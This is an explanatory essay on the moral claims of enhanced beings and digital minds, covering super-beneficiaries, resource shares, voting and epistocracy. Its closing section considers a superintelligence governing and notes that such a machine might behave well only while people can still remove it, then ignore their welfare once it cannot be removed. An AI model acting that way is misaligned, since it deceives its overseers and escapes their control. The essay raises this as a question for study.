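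Others think humans have priority because they belong to our species. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought humans could favour their own kind without claiming to be more important from the universe's point of view. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* compares this with the special concern people may have for friends, family or country. It concludes that such partiality could at most set limits on enhancement. Parents may save their own child first, but not by taking another child's organs. If humans may favour their own species, it seems that a superior species may also favour its own members over us.

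In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Douglas is sympathetic to the idea that enhancement could create beings of higher moral status. He is replying to Nicholas Agar, who thinks that creating them would be wrong because it would become permissible to harm ordinary people in more situations. For example, it might become permissible to use people in lethal experiments to develop medicines for the new beings. Agar expects people to be worse off overall, just as rhesus monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist.

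Douglas replies that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that the enhanced beings would always act morally. So the right comparison is with a world where humans treated monkeys only in justified ways, and monkeys might not be worse off there. Even if ordinary people were worse off, the good lives of the enhanced beings might outweigh that loss. Douglas imagines a world that contains every present animal except humans, and an observer who can add humans. They would harm the other animals, but it is not obvious that adding them would be wrong. *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (Douglas 2013) also considers whether creating enhanced beings would worsen the overall distribution of protection from harm, not only whether ordinary humans would have less protection.

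The argument shows that higher status alone would not make it wrong to create such beings. It is less reassuring about building a superintelligence, because Douglas assumes the new beings would behave morally. A highly capable machine might not, and it could harm people whether or not it had a moral right to.

### Digital minds that gain more from resources

Some digital minds could have strong claims on resources without being especially intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish a super-patient, whose moral status is higher than a human's, from a super-beneficiary, which is much better than a human at turning resources into well-being. They focus on super-beneficiaries because even people who think all persons are equal may have to accept that one being can benefit more than another.

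One argument starts from the assumption that suitably designed machines could be conscious, or could have interests for some other reason. Such a machine might need much less energy than a person. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one. If those minds also thought 1,000 times as fast, together they might experience 120,000 months in that year.

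Engineers might also give digital minds stronger pleasures than humans can feel. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains more intense than the greatest pleasures because an animal can lose its whole future to a fire within seconds but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal. Designers would not have to copy this imbalance. They could even create a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, that mind would be well off, but many philosophers would doubt that satisfying such a wish makes a life go well.

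*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but list among the advantages of digital minds that they could be very numerous. A trillion minds could have a stronger combined claim than eight billion people even if each mind benefited no more than one person does. The distinction between how much each mind benefits and how many minds there are matters to people who deny that small benefits to many individuals can add up to outweigh a great loss to one.

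Large numbers of digital minds could cause serious problems for ordinary principles of fairness. Suppose a government had $100 trillion a year to share equally among ten billion people, or $10,000 each. If a trillion digital minds were also entitled to equal shares, everyone would receive about $99. That might be plenty for a digital mind but far too little for a person. If every mind also had one vote, the digital minds could outvote humans by 100 to one.

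If only total well-being mattered, it would be best to give the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives them 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. If total wealth had grown a millionfold, the human share would still be 100 times all of today's wealth. Total well-being would be almost as high as if humans received nothing, and most people might find their share nearly as good as having everything. But such a small share would be disastrous if wealth grew much less.

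Making the agreement last would be harder. Shulman and Bostrom note that if humans could have a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit reproduction, and if people could copy themselves, the copies might have to share one vote. Similar rules for digital minds therefore need not be discriminatory. Engineers might also design the minds to support human rights and property. That could keep the peace, but the minds' agreement would mean less because they were designed to give it.

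### Who may rule

Mill believed that everyone's interests counted, but that some people should have more votes than others. In 1859 he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. He later added that the educated, as a group, should never have enough votes to outvote everyone else. Britain gave some university graduates and owners of business premises an extra vote until 1948, though mainly for historical reasons rather than Mill's.

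In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. Brennan thinks citizens can fairly object to ignorant voters, just as a defendant could object to a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence or didn't understand it. One of his proposals lets everyone vote but also asks them factual questions about politics. Statisticians would then estimate what the whole population would have chosen if it had been well informed. These questions test political knowledge, which is different from intelligence, so even a brilliant physicist could fail them.

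A large group can sometimes judge better than an expert. Suppose 10,001 voters choose between two policies, and each voter has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the better one. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter's chance is 49 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Brennan thinks voters often make the same mistakes, so adding more voters does not help. The same problem would affect an electorate of 10,000 copies of one digital mind, because every copy might make the same error.

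In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about how to govern, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He argues that expertise gives others a reason to listen, but authority requires a justification that no reasonable citizen could reject, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Even if educated voters know more on average, they may share unnoticed biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good.

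Brennan's method is meant to correct for differences in voters' income, race and sex, so it partly addresses the worry about bias. But it can't correct for biases that its designers haven't noticed, and whoever chooses the questions could influence every election.

Estlund's requirement assumes that people are entitled to a justification they can accept, which Arneson is less willing to grant. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a handout on his view, explains that he rejects any natural right, independent of its usefulness, to an equal say in making laws and choosing rulers. If democracy is justified only by its results, there would be a strong case for replacing it with a machine that reliably governed better.

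Test scores could not establish that reliability, because a machine might predict the effects of a tax perfectly and still give no weight to the welfare of the people who pay it. Voters would also need to know that the machine would keep governing well after they lost the power to remove it, and its performance while they still had that power would be weak evidence of that.

Parents have authority over children partly because they know more, and a superintelligence might claim similar authority over adults. But parents' authority is temporary, and they must use it for the child's benefit. It also rests on the fact that young children cannot yet understand and weigh the reasons for important decisions. Adults would not lose that ability because a machine had become better at it. They could ask the machine for advice, or authorise it to make certain decisions, as governments authorise central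 banks to set interest rates. Its authority would then come from the people who authorised it, and they could take it back only if they had kept the power to do so.
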